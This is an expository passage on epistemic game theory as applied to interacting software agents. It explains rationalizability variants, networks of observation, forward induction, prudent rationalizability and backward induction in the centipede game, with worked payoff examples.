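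Δ-rationalizability does not require choosing a list. For simultaneous games, Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that it gives exactly the combinations of payoff types and actions that occur in some Bayesian equilibrium consistent with Δ, as long as every payoff type has at least one surviving action. Their proof, like that of the theorem about common belief in rationality, constructs a type for each surviving combination. These types need not share a common prior, and requiring one would exclude some of the combinations. Agents from separate developers may lack a common prior, so the wider prediction seems safer for them.

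### Facts that an agent observes

The analyst supplies Δ, but agents can also learn partial facts by observing what others do. Each of these facts concerns a choice that some agent actually makes and must be able to justify. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1991), in *Rationalizable Conjectural Equilibrium*, give each player a signal that depends on the others' actions. In a rationalizable conjectural equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply to a conjecture that fits the player's signal, and it is common knowledge that all players choose this way. The concept lies between rationalizability and Nash equilibrium, which requires players to observe one another's actions perfectly.

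Suppose, for instance, that the agents in the channel game have settled into a routine and each sees its own payoff. If Ann uses Low and Bob uses High, both see zero. Ann can infer that Bob uses High, and Low is not a best reply to High. The mismatch cannot last, although common belief in rationality alone allowed it. *Rationalizable conjectural equilibrium* (Esponda, 2013) describes the concept in its title as combining learning from feedback with introspection. Without introspection, players' beliefs need only fit their own observations, as in self-confirming equilibrium.

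Two agents can observe each other's actions and still disagree about what a third will do. The following bet is modelled on an example in *Who Observes Whom* (FayazBakhsh and Fazli, 2026). Ann and Bob can bet 1 on whether Carol will show heads or tails. Each pays a fee of 0.1 if the bet goes ahead, and Carol doesn't care which side she shows. Ann is certain of heads and Bob is certain of tails, so each expects to gain 0.9. Each sees that the other has accepted, and each can regard the other as rational, but neither sees Carol's choice. In a Nash equilibrium, both would have the same, correct conjecture about Carol. Their expected payoffs from the bet would then add up to −0.2, so at least one of them would decline.

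### Networks of observation

FayazBakhsh and Fazli study agents that can see the complete strategies of some others. They represent this as a network in which a link from Ann to Bob means that Ann observes Bob's strategy, including the probabilities if he randomises. Who observes whom is common knowledge. One example they have in mind is agents that play through randomised programs others can audit.

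Their prediction contains every strategy profile that belongs to some self-sustaining set. A set of profiles is self-sustaining if, in every profile in the set, each player's strategy is a best reply to some conjecture about what is being played. The conjecture may give probability only to profiles in the same set that match both what the player observes and the player's own strategy. They must match the player's own strategy because players know that anyone watching them sees what they really do.

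With no links, the prediction is rationalizability with correlated conjectures. With every possible link, all players know what the others do, and only Nash equilibria remain, as in the simplest case that Aumann and Brandenburger consider. Adding a link can shrink the prediction but never enlarge it. Every Nash equilibrium remains possible on every network, so the prediction is never empty.

Matching pennies, in which Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ, shows that one link can determine a player's strategy. Without links, each player may show heads with any probability. If a link lets Ann observe Bob's strategy, and he shows heads with probability above 1/2, her only best reply is to always show heads. Bob knows that she sees his strategy, so he must expect heads, and his best reply is to always show tails. He therefore can't justify a probability above 1/2, and the same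 argument with heads and tails swapped rules out anything below 1/2. Bob must show heads with probability exactly 1/2. Ann may still do anything, because every strategy gives her an expected payoff of zero against his. If Bob could see her strategy too, she would also have to show heads with probability 1/2.

In any two-player game with one link, the observed player can use a strategy if and only if it is part of some Nash equilibrium, and the observer can use any best reply to that strategy. Suppose Ann observes Bob. Bob may not know which best reply Ann will choose, but any mixture of her best replies to his strategy is also a best reply. His strategy is a best reply to the mixture he expects, so it forms a Nash equilibrium with that mixture.

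In the channel game, Bob must then use High, Low or the mixed strategy of the third equilibrium. If he uses a single channel, Ann matches it. An outsider still can't tell which channel they will use, whereas common belief that each will choose High with probability at least 1/2 was enough to determine it. Full access to one agent's strategy can therefore narrow an outsider's predictions less than a vague expectation that both agents share.

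### The difficulty of computing the prediction

A predicted profile is easy to find when there are no links, but FayazBakhsh and Fazli prove that finding one is PPAD-hard with even one link. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A typical problem involves an enormous set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A path that starts at one point must therefore end at another. A short program can list any point's neighbours, but the number of points can grow exponentially with the program's length, so following the path may take too long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and many computer scientists doubt that one exists.

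Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest problems in PPAD. If Ann observes Bob, every predicted strategy of Bob's is part of a Nash equilibrium, and solving one linear program gives a strategy for Ann that completes the equilibrium. A fast way to find predictions would therefore let us find Nash equilibria quickly too. The same holds for any larger network with at least one link, because two linked players could be playing a hard game while the others' choices affect nobody.

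PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, so many games may still be easy to solve. Checking a proposed prediction can also be much easier than finding one. With two players and one link, checking takes a single linear program. If the players form a hierarchy where each observes everyone below, an analyst can fix the strategy of the bottom player, whom all the others see, and work upward through smaller games. A correct prediction then has a proof of manageable length relative to the size of the payoff table.

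Cycles of observation cause a different problem. Suppose Ann observes Bob, Bob observes Carol, and Carol observes Ann. Each decides whether to act, and a player who doesn't act gets 0. A player who acts gains 1 if the player they don't observe also acts, and loses 2 if the player they do observe acts. If Bob acts with probability b and Ann expects Carol to act with probability c, Ann's expected payoff from acting is c − 2b, so she is willing to act only if c is at least 2b.

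In profiles where all three players act with positive probability, b can't exceed 1/2, because c can't exceed 1. The same reasoning applies to each player in the cycle, so the first round eliminates all such profiles in which anyone acts with probability above 1/2. In the second round, Ann can no longer expect Carol to act with probability above 1/2, so b can't exceed 1/4. The limit halves every round but never reaches zero, so elimination never ends, even though each player has only two actions.

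In this game, it matters little in practice that the process never ends. After ten rounds the limit is below 0.1 percent, and one can infer from the pattern that no profile in which all three act with positive probability survives in the end. But other games may not have such an obvious pattern. FayazBakhsh and Fazli leave open whether any method can determine, for every network, whether a given profile belongs to the prediction.

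### Agents whose code others can read

If Ann can read the code of Bob's agent, she may not need a theory to predict it. The theorem about one link is more useful to an outsider, such as a regulator, who can't read the code but knows that Ann can. If Bob's agent is rational and takes account of Ann's access, the outsider can conclude that Bob's strategy is part of some Nash equilibrium. This doesn't follow if Ann reads the code in secret, because Bob could then show heads every time in matching pennies, expecting her to show tails.

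It also matters whether the code reveals an agent's probabilities or the action it will actually take. Suppose Ann sees which side of the coin Bob will show. If it is heads, Bob knows that she will match it, so he should have shown tails. The same reasoning rules out tails. No prediction therefore remains if the analyst considers only definite actions. FayazBakhsh and Fazli prove that for every network with at least one link, there is some game in which this happens. A developer could therefore safely publish how an agent randomises in a game like matching pennies, but not the random numbers it will use.

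The model has another limit, which matters more for software. Observation gives Ann information, but neither player can use the link to influence the other. When Bob considers a different strategy, he assumes that Ann's will stay the same. FayazBakhsh and Fazli illustrate the consequences with this game:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 2.5, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

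In the only Nash equilibrium, Ann plays Top half the time, Bob plays Left with probability 2/3, and Bob expects 1.5. If Ann observes Bob, he must still play Left with probability 2/3, but she may play any strategy. He averages 7/3 if she always plays Top and 2/3 if she always plays Bottom. But if Bob's developer publishes a program that always plays Left and can't change it afterwards, Ann's best reply is Top and Bob gets 2 for certain. The network model excludes this program because Bob would prefer Right if Ann kept playing Top. A model in which Bob commits first and Ann responds fits published code better.

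In the prisoner's dilemma, the network model predicts that both agents defect even if each can read the other's code, because defection is the best reply to every conjecture about what the other will do. But a program that cooperates only if it finds that the other program will cooperate too could give the other developer a reason to choose cooperation. The network model leaves out such programs because it doesn't let an agent's strategy depend on what the agent reads in another's code.

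## What changes when agents move in sequence?

When agents move in sequence, a move can reveal something about the agent that made it. It can also come as a surprise, and an agent that had ruled it out then needs new beliefs before it can choose well. A standard example is the battle of the sexes with an outside option. Ann moves first. If she chooses Out, the game ends and both players get 2. If she chooses In, Bob sees this, and then both choose at the same time:

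| After In | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Ann chooses In, both players want to coordinate, but Ann prefers T and L while Bob prefers B and R. Out is always better for Ann than going In and playing B, which gives her at most 1. If she thinks Bob will choose L with probability q, going In and playing T gives her an expected payoff of 3q, which is better than Out when q is above 2/3. Bob prefers L if, after seeing In, he thinks Ann will play T with probability above 3/4. The prediction therefore depends on what Bob would think after seeing In, even if he had been certain that Ann would choose Out.

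### Conditional beliefs and sequential best replies

*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2001) sets two conditions on an agent's conditional beliefs. First, at each point in the game, the agent may give positive probability only to strategies that could have led there. Second, its beliefs must obey the chain rule, which means that the agent updates by Bayes' rule whenever it had given the new information positive probability.

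Suppose Bob initially assigns probability 0.9 to Out, 0.08 to In followed by T, and 0.02 to In followed by B. If Ann goes In, he divides 0.08 by 0.1, the total probability he gave to In, and now gives T a probability of 0.8. He then expects 0.8 from L and 0.6 from R, so he chooses L. If he had started out certain of Out, the chain rule wouldn't apply, and after In he could believe anything about T and B.

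A sequential best reply is a strategy that maximises expected payoff at every point the strategy can reach, given the conjecture the agent holds there. This is a stricter requirement than being a best reply to the agent's initial conjecture. If Bob is initially certain of Out, he expects 2 whether he plans L or R, so both are best replies to that conjecture. But if he would expect T after In, only L is a sequential best reply.

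### Three rules for surprises

Initial, backward and strong rationalizability all eliminate strategies in rounds, but now a strategy must be a sequential best reply to some permitted system of conditional beliefs. They differ in which beliefs they permit:

- Under initial rationalizability, an agent must start out certain that the others use strategies that have survived so far. After a surprise it may believe anything, including that the others are irrational.
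- Under backward rationalizability, an agent must be certain at every point that the others will continue as some surviving strategy would from there, whatever they did before. For this purpose, a strategy must be optimal even at points that the strategy itself avoids.
- Under strong rationalizability, an agent that reaches some point looks for the latest round in which a surviving strategy could have led there. It must then be certain that the others use strategies that survived that round.

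In the outside-option game, the first round is the same for all three. It eliminates Ann's strategy of going In and playing B, because Out is better for her. Both of Bob's strategies remain, because he may expect either T or B after In.

Initial rationalizability removes nothing more. In the second round, Bob must start out certain that Ann will choose either Out or In followed by T. If he gives In any positive probability, the chain rule makes him certain of T once he sees In, and he chooses L. But he may also start out certain of Out. If Ann then goes In, he may decide that she is irrational, expect B and choose R. Since Bob may choose L or R, Ann may go In or stay out. The possible outcomes are Out, In followed by T and L, and In followed by T and R. In the last of these, Ann went In because she expected L, but Bob wrongly expected B, and both get nothing.

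Backward rationalizability permits the same three outcomes for a different reason. After Ann plays In, Bob must expect her to choose well from then on. But B is a good choice for her if she expects R, and she can justify expecting R. So Bob may regard In as a mistake that has no bearing on what she does next.

Under strong rationalizability, Bob cannot dismiss the move in this way. Only one strategy that survived the first round has Ann choosing In, and it continues with T. After In, Bob must therefore be certain that Ann plays T, so we eliminate R in the second round. In the third round, Ann must expect L and thus a payoff of 3 from In, so we eliminate Out. The only remaining outcome is In followed by T and L.

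An example from Catonini (2017), *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, shows how initial and backward rationalizability differ. Ann can offer a bribe to Bob, a public official. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, Bob can report her or accept. If he reports her, she gets −2 and he gets 0. If he accepts, Ann can carry out her plan, which gives each of them 1, or confess to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and Bob −3.

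Backward rationalizability gives one outcome here. Ann would carry out the plan, so Bob would accept, so Ann offers the bribe. Initial rationalizability also allows Ann to make no offer because she expects Bob to report her. Bob may indeed plan to report her. If he was certain that she wouldn't offer a bribe, he may take an offer as a sign that she is irrational and might confess. The table lists the predictions for both games:

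| | Outside-option game | Bribery game |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rationalizability | Out; In, T, L; In, T, R | No offer; offer and report; offer, accept, carry out |
| Backward rationalizability | Out; In, T, L; In, T, R | Offer, accept, carry out |
| Strong rationalizability | In, T, L | Offer, accept, carry out |

### Reading a move for its purpose

Strong rationalizability captures forward induction, which means inferring what an agent intends to do next from its past move. Ann gives up a guaranteed payoff of 2 by going In. Only T can give her more, so if she is rational and goes In, she must intend to play T. Battigalli and Siniscalchi credit Elon Kohlberg with the earliest example they know of this reasoning.

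Battigalli and Siniscalchi's formal account rests on strong belief. An agent strongly believes a claim if it is certain of the claim at the start and stays certain unless the evidence contradicts it. They use this idea to define degrees of strategic sophistication. At the first degree, an agent is rational. At the second, it also strongly believes that the others are rational. At the third, it also strongly believes that the others have reached the second degree, and so on. If a move shows that another agent falls short of one degree, the observer assumes the highest degree that still fits. They prove that the strongly rationalizable strategies are exactly those consistent with every degree, provided that the model of the agents' beliefs includes every possible system of conditional beliefs.

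Common belief in rationality at the start of the game is a much weaker assumption. It allows Ann to choose Out while Bob plans to play R if she chooses In. Bob would stop believing that Ann is rational only if she chose In, which neither of them expects.

In games where agents move one at a time, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between outcomes, strong rationalizability leads to the same outcome as backward induction, the method of working back from the last move. But agents may have quite different expectations about what would follow a surprise. Battigalli and Siniscalchi illustrate this with a game by Philip Reny in which Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue, up to four moves in all:

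| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

Backward reasoning starts at move 4, where Bob would stop. Ann would therefore stop at move 3, Bob at move 2, and Ann at move 1. Suppose Ann continues at move 1 anyway. If Bob reasons backward, he still expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. If he reasons forward, he notices that if Ann planned to stop at move 3, she would have given up a payoff of 3 for at most 2. She can only be hoping for 4, so he expects her to continue again at move 3. He therefore continues at move 2 and plans to stop at move 4. Ann does best to stop at move 1 whichever way Bob reasons, so an observer who sees only that would not learn how Bob responds to surprises.

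### How an added restriction can admit new outcomes

In sequential games, unlike simultaneous ones, tightening a restriction on beliefs can add strategies to the prediction, because it leaves players fewer ways to explain a surprising move. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2009), in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, give an example from traffic. Suppose it is transparent that everyone expects others to drive on the right, and that everyone dislikes accidents. If Ann sees Bob driving on the left, she can't suppose that he expected her to drive on the left too, so she can only conclude that he is irrational.

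Suppose it is likewise transparent in the outside-option game that Ann expects R. She then expects 2 from Out, 0 from In followed by T, and 1 from In followed by B. Only Out survives the first round for Ann, while both L and R survive for Bob. In every later round, none of Ann's surviving strategies leads to In, so strong rationalizability does not constrain what Bob believes after In. He may therefore expect B and plan R, which makes Ann's expectation reasonable. The procedure ends with Out, which strong rationalizability excluded when there was no restriction. Under initial rationalizability, the same restriction would have selected Out from the three outcomes already possible.

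Strongly believing two claims together differs from strongly believing each of them. Suppose the claims are that Ann is rational and that she expects R. Each is consistent with In, since a rational Ann might expect L and an irrational Ann might expect R, but together they imply Out. If Bob strongly believed each claim separately, he would have to be certain of both after In, which is impossible. If he strongly believes only their conjunction, In refutes it and he may drop either claim. But if Ann's expecting R is a transparent restriction, Bob never drops it, so after In he must give up his belief that she is rational.

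An outside analyst may not know which beliefs the setting rules out. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, therefore ask what forward induction can lead to in any setting whatever. Their answer uses extensive-form best response sets. Such a set consists of some strategies for Ann and some for Bob. For each of Ann's strategies in it, there must be a system of conditional beliefs with these properties:

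1. The strategy is a sequential best reply to those beliefs.
2. Ann strongly believes that Bob uses one of his strategies in the set.
3. Every other sequential best reply to the same beliefs is also in the set.

The same must hold for Bob. Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that, in any setting, the strategies consistent with every degree of strategic sophistication form such a set. Conversely, every nonempty set of this kind describes behaviour in some setting. If agents interpret surprises according to strong belief, these sets are also exactly the predictions that Δ-rationalizability can give as the restriction Δ varies.

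The third condition rules out some sets that look self-supporting. In one of Battigalli and Friedenberg's examples, Ann can take a guaranteed 2 or go in and choose Up, Middle or Down. If she goes in, she gets 4 from Up when Bob chooses Left, 4 from Middle when he chooses Center, and nothing otherwise. Bob's best choice is Center against Up or Middle, and Left against Down. Ann can justify taking the 2 only if she considers Left and Center equally likely, but with that belief, going in and choosing Up or Middle is just as good. If Bob sees her go in, he must therefore expect Up or Middle rather than Down, so he always chooses Center. Ann can work this out, so she can no longer consider Left and Center equally likely, and she can't justify taking the 2.

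The outside-option game has three extensive-form best response sets. The first contains In followed by T for Ann and L for Bob, which is the prediction without restrictions. The second contains Out for Ann and only R for Bob, and the third contains Out for Ann and both L and R for Bob. An analyst who knows nothing about the setting therefore can't say whether Ann will go In. But no set includes Ann going In and the players then failing to coordinate, an outcome that both initial and backward rationalizability allow.

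These results also led Battigalli and Friedenberg to correct the 2003 definition of Δ-rationalizability for sequential games. That definition required an agent to strongly believe only that the others use strategies from the latest round. Under some restrictions on beliefs, an agent could forget the earlier rounds after a surprise. The corrected definition requires strong belief in the results of every round. The applications in the 2003 paper still hold because the two definitions agree under the restrictions used there.

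### Which belief gives way first?

Whether a restriction has this effect depends on how firmly agents hold it. If Ann is supposed to expect that Bob will report her in the bribery game, an offer shows that she is irrational or that she doesn't expect this. Catonini argues that which of these Bob concludes depends on where the expectation comes from. If it comes from a social convention that always holds, Bob may doubt Ann's rationality rather than her expectation. He can then expect her to confess, and so report her, which is why she doesn't offer. But if officials are not generally thought honest and Bob has only announced that he would report a bribe, he will probably conclude from an offer that Ann didn't believe him. He then expects her to carry out her plan, and he accepts.

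For this second case, Catonini proposes selective rationalizability. The analyst first finds the strongly rationalizable strategies, then applies the restriction. After a surprise, agents keep as much of their belief in one another's rationality as the evidence permits, and drop the restriction if the two conflict. The surviving strategies are always strongly rationalizable, so restrictions can no longer bring back excluded outcomes. In the bribery game no strategies survive, because strong rationalizability requires Ann to expect Bob to accept and the restriction requires her to expect him to report her. Bob's announcement is therefore not credible.

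Selective rationalizability puts rationality first, and its predictions can differ from those of a procedure that puts the restriction first. Catonini reports that for some games and restrictions, both procedures give predictions but the predictions don't overlap. He also shows that they lead to the same outcomes when the restriction specifies a single path of play. In his view, putting rationality first suits non-binding agreements, since these are only talk. A developer who relies on a published convention to predict other agents would therefore need to know whether those agents would still trust the convention after seeing someone apparently break it.

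### Purpose or accident?

Strong rationalizability requires agents to treat a surprising move as deliberate whenever they can, but the move may be an error or a fault. Suppose a fault in Ann's software can make it go In and then pick T or B at random. If Bob updates his beliefs in the ordinary way, he should answer In with L only if, before seeing the move, he considered a deliberate In at least as likely as a faulty one. If he was almost sure that a working Ann would choose Out, even a rare fault could be the more likely explanation. Strong rationalizability rules out this explanation by assumption, however common faults are.

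Agents can instead look for the simplest explanation of an unexpected move and ignore motives. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) applies this idea to equilibria. When play reaches a point that the equilibrium rules out, the agents explain this by the smallest sufficient set of departures from the equilibrium strategies. They consider the structure of the game tree but not the payoffs. In one equilibrium of the outside-option game, Ann chooses Out but would play B after In, and Bob would answer In with R. If Ann goes In, one departure is enough to explain it, so Bob assumes that she will otherwise keep to her strategy and play B, and he chooses R. His response supports Ann's choice of Out, which forward induction excludes.

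Milchtaich describes this principle as simple but crude, and suggests refining it so that beliefs about past departures fit the interests of the agents that departed. He notes that the simplest explanation may have to be rejected if it implies a strictly dominated strategy and another explanation doesn't. This problem arises in the outside-option game, where Out strictly dominates Ann's strategy of going In and playing B, but not her strategy of going In and playing T.

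Battigalli and Siniscalchi defend strong rationalizability without claiming that it is the right account of forward induction. They acknowledge that it makes "rather strong assumptions" about how agents revise their beliefs, but their theorem states those assumptions exactly, so users can judge whether they are plausible in a given setting.

Their framework also lets an analyst model faults by adding a payoff type that is indifferent among its actions and so may behave like the faulty software. Suppose Bob gives this type a probability of 0.001 and is certain that a normal Ann would choose Out. If he sees In, he becomes certain that Ann is faulty, considers T and B equally likely, and chooses R. A normal Ann who foresees this chooses Out. Bob may instead expect a normal Ann to choose In, in which case he chooses L. Strong rationalizability therefore allows all three outcomes again. Including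 possible faults in the model can defend the concept against the objection, but in this game the concept then no longer gives a sharp prediction.

### How orderly must revised beliefs be?

The chain rule places few constraints on how an agent's beliefs fit together across different points it did not expect to reach. *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) compares three standards. Forward consistency requires only that an agent update its earlier beliefs whenever it can. Standard consistency also requires an agent to hold the same beliefs about the others whenever it has the same information about them, whatever it has done itself. Complete consistency requires an agent's beliefs to fit together as if it could also condition on any hypothetical fact about the others' strategies.

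Suppose Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe decides whether to quit or continue. Isa is certain that he will quit, but he continues. She has learned the same thing about Joe whether she chose Left or Right. Forward consistency still allows her to expect different things from him in the two cases, but standard consistency does not.

Complete consistency also rules out certain cycles in beliefs. In another of their examples, Isa can arrange to learn that Joe has chosen one of two particular options. If she learned that he chose a or b, she would think a more likely. If she learned that he chose b or c, she would think b more likely, and if she learned that he chose a or c, she would think c more likely. No single ranking of the three options by likelihood fits these beliefs, but standard consistency permits them if she was initially certain that he would choose something else.

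Battigalli and colleagues prove that all three standards give the same strongly rationalizable behaviour. If Isa goes Right, she never reaches the point after Left, so what she would have believed there doesn't affect whether her actual moves are optimal. An analyst can therefore replace that belief with a more orderly one and still justify the same behaviour. They argue that the result extends to initial and backward rationalizability. The result also means that an agent need not work out in advance what it would believe after every possible surprise. It can plan for the points it considers possible and replan if it turns out to be wrong.

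The standards may lead to different predictions if the analyst also restricts beliefs. In one version of Isa's game, a belief system that is forward consistent but not standard consistent can justify two strategies, one starting with Left and one with Right. Each strategy can also be justified by some standard consistent system, but no such system justifies exactly that pair. If the analyst allowed only the first system and also required standard consistency, no belief system would remain.

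### Adding caution

An agent may be certain of something and still want to guard against being wrong. Suppose the channel game is changed so that each agent gets 2 if both choose High and 0 otherwise, even if both choose Low. Ann can still justify Low if she is certain that Bob will choose Low, because she then gets 0 from either channel. A cautious Ann would choose High in case Bob does too.

Prudent rationalizability adds such caution to strong rationalizability. Heifetz and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for games in which players may discover new options as they play. In each round of elimination, an agent's beliefs at any point in the game must give positive probability to exactly those strategies of the other agents that have survived so far and could have led to that point. Earlier rounds require positive probability for more strategies, so beliefs that justify a strategy in a late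 round may not meet the requirement of an earlier one. It is therefore unclear what an agent could believe that would justify its strategy in every round.

In *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, De Vito (2025) solves this with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. An agent gives every strategy of the other agents a positive probability, but considers some strategies infinitely more likely than others. At every point in the game, each strategy that could have led there and survived a given round of elimination must be infinitely more likely than all those eliminated in that round or earlier. One system of beliefs can meet this requirement for all rounds at once. If no strategy that survived the latest round could have produced a move, the agent falls back on the strategies that survived the round before, as it does under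 strong rationalizability.

De Vito proves that this definition gives the same strategies as the earlier one, and that both give the strategies that survive iterated admissibility, the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy, or a mixture, never does worse and sometimes does better. An analyst can therefore find the prediction from a payoff table, without going through the tree:

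| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann: In, then T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: In, then B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In the outside-option game, Out dominates the bottom row, so we remove that row first. L and R are then equally good for Bob against Out, but L is better against In followed by T, so we remove R. Ann now gets 3 from In and 2 from Out, so she goes In. Strong rationalizability gives the same result.

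The two concepts' predictions can differ, as in the altered channel game, where strong rationalizability permits Low. Caution can also conflict with forward induction, because a strategy may be strongly rationalizable but imprudent. De Vito interprets prudent rationalizability as resolving this conflict in favour of caution. After a surprise, agents who practise it still assume that the other agent is cautious, even if that means its behaviour is not strongly rationalizable.

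This kind of caution doesn't answer the objection about faults. In the outside-option game, a cautious Bob gives some probability to Ann going In and then playing B, but he must consider this infinitely less likely than her going In and playing T, so he still answers In with L. He would choose R only if he assigned an ordinary probability to Ann going In by fault, and that probability was large enough compared with that of her going In deliberately.

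## Does cooperation unravel when the number of rounds is known?

When agents meet repeatedly, each may cooperate now so that the other will cooperate later. This reason disappears in the last round. If both agents know which round is last and expect defection in it, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either. By backward induction, the same argument applies to every earlier round, so neither agent cooperates at all. Whether the argument holds depends on what an agent would believe if the other cooperated anyway.

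### The centipede game

The difficulty is easiest to see in a game where agents move one at a time. In the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players take turns to stop or continue. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a version with four moves:

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
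| Bob stops at move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

At move 4, Bob gets 4 if he stops and 3 if he continues, so he stops. Ann therefore gets 3 if she stops at move 3 and 2 if she continues, so she stops too. By the same reasoning, Bob stops at move 2 to get 2 instead of 1, and Ann stops at move 1 to get 1 instead of 0. The game ends at move 1 with Ann getting 1 and Bob getting nothing, although both would have done better if it had reached move 3.

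Each step back needs a further assumption about beliefs. Ann stops at move 3 because she believes Bob is rational. Bob stops at move 2 because he believes that Ann is rational and that she will still believe at move 3 that he is. But Bob can act on this belief only if Ann continues at move 1, and by the same reasoning she will stop there.

### What should Bob think if Ann continues?

Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, discusses a game that differs from this one only in Ann's payoffs at the first two stopping points. He lists three theories that Bob might form about Ann after she continues:

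- Ann is irrational and continues with probability 1/2 whenever she moves.
- Ann is rational, but she thinks that Bob is irrational and continues with probability 1/2 whenever he moves.
- Ann is rational and believes that Bob is too, but she expects him to conclude that she moves at random.

Bob gets 2 if he stops now. If he continues, he gets 1 if Ann stops at move 3, or 4 if she continues and he stops at move 4. He should therefore continue if he thinks she will continue with probability above 1/3. If Ann moves at random, he should continue, since he expects (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 from doing so. If Ann thinks that Bob moves at random, she expects 3.5 from continuing at move 3 and only 3 from stopping, so she will continue and Bob should too. But if she is only counting on Bob to think her irrational, she will stop at move 3, and he should stop now.

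In each theory, some player is irrational or suspects that another is. Bob can't avoid this, because if he still believed at move 2 that both players are rational, that both believe this, and so on, he would stop there, and a rational Ann who foresaw this would not have continued. *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny, 1995) shows that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every play of a game. So once Ann has continued, Bob no longer holds the belief that justified stopping, and Ben-Porath sees no clear reason to prefer one replacement to another.

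If Ann thinks Bob will continue at move 2 with probability above 1/3, her best plan is to continue at move 1 and stop at move 3. She can expect this of Bob and still believe he is rational, because he may have been certain that she would stop at move 1 and may conclude, when she doesn't, that she is irrational. Common belief in rationality at the start of the game, which initial rationalizability assumes, therefore doesn't imply the backward-induction outcome.

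Ben-Porath determines exactly which outcomes it allows when the agents move one at a time, see every earlier move, and no agent gets the same payoff from two different endings. They are the outcomes that remain after removing all weakly dominated strategies once and then repeatedly removing strictly dominated ones. In the centipede game, Bob's strategy of continuing at both his moves is weakly dominated by continuing once and then stopping. Once that strategy is removed, Ann's strategy of continuing twice is strictly dominated by a mixture that stops at move 1 with probability 0.1 and at move 3 with probability 0.9. The mixture gives her 0.1 instead of 0 if Bob stops at move 2, and 2.8 instead of 2 if he stops at move 4. No remaining strategy is strictly dominated, so the game may end at move 1, 2 or 3.

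The later endings are possible only if Ann's continuing is a complete surprise to Bob. If he had given it even a tiny probability, the chain rule would apply, and he would remain certain that she was rational and would stop at move 3, so he would stop at move 2. Ben-Porath notes that in his four-move game, Ann stops at once if rationality is common belief at the start and she is certain that Bob gave her actual first move positive probability. She can hope to do better by continuing only if he had ruled that move out. For centipede games of any length, he gives a more demanding condition with the same result. Besides common belief in rationality, each agent must give positive probability to the other's true strategy and beliefs, and this too must be common belief at the start.

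In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), the economist Robert Aumann proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome when agents move one at a time and see every earlier move. This doesn't contradict Ben-Porath, because Aumann judges Bob's plan for move 2 by what Bob knows before the game starts, whereas Ben-Porath judges it by what Bob would believe on reaching that move. Ben-Porath's test seems more relevant for an agent that may really have to act at move 2. The economist Ken Binmore, who questioned backward induction in 1987, later replied to Aumann in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, where he regards it as generally accepted that rational players need not keep to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation.

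Ben-Porath finds one set of assumptions that restores the argument. Suppose it is common belief at the start that the agents are rational but that any move may go wrong with a small probability. Bob can then explain Ann's move as a slip and still believe she is rational, so he expects her to stop at move 3 and stops himself. If the probability of a slip is small enough, all players choose their backward-induction strategies. But this requires them to believe that further slips are unlikely even after seeing one. That belief is more reasonable after a random glitch than after a software bug, which may well repeat the error. If Bob thinks a bug gives Ann more than a 1/3 chance of continuing at move 3, he should continue.

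### The same outcome from different strategies

Strong rationalizability doesn't leave Bob free to choose among the three theories. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that it solves the centipede game in four rounds of elimination:

1. Bob does better to stop at move 4 than to continue, so we remove his strategy of continuing at both moves.
2. Ann can no longer hope that Bob will continue at move 4, so we remove her strategy of continuing at both moves.
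3. If Ann continues at move 1, Bob must now believe that she plans to stop at move 3. We remove his strategy of continuing at move 2 and stopping at move 4.
4. Ann must expect Bob to stop at move 2, so we remove her strategy of continuing at move 1.

None of Ann's remaining strategies continues at move 1. If she continues anyway, Bob looks for the latest round of elimination in which one of her strategies could explain the move, and he finds her plan to stop at move 3. He cannot conclude that she moves at random, because this plan is a more sophisticated explanation.

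Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, proves that strong rationalizability leads to the backward-induction outcome in every finite game with perfect information and no relevant ties. Perfect information means that agents move one at a time and see every earlier move. A game has no relevant ties if, for any two endings, the player who moves where the paths to them separate gets different payoffs from the two.

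When a player's payoffs are tied, there may be no single predicted outcome. Suppose Ann can take 1 for herself or let Bob decide whether she gets 0 or 2, and Bob's payoff is the same whichever he picks. Bob may pick either, so Ann can justify either choice.

Battigalli's theorem is about the moves agents actually make, not their full plans. In Philip Reny's stopping game, described earlier, both methods predict that Ann stops at move 1, but they differ on what Bob would do at move 2. This difference matters if Ann's software continues by accident.

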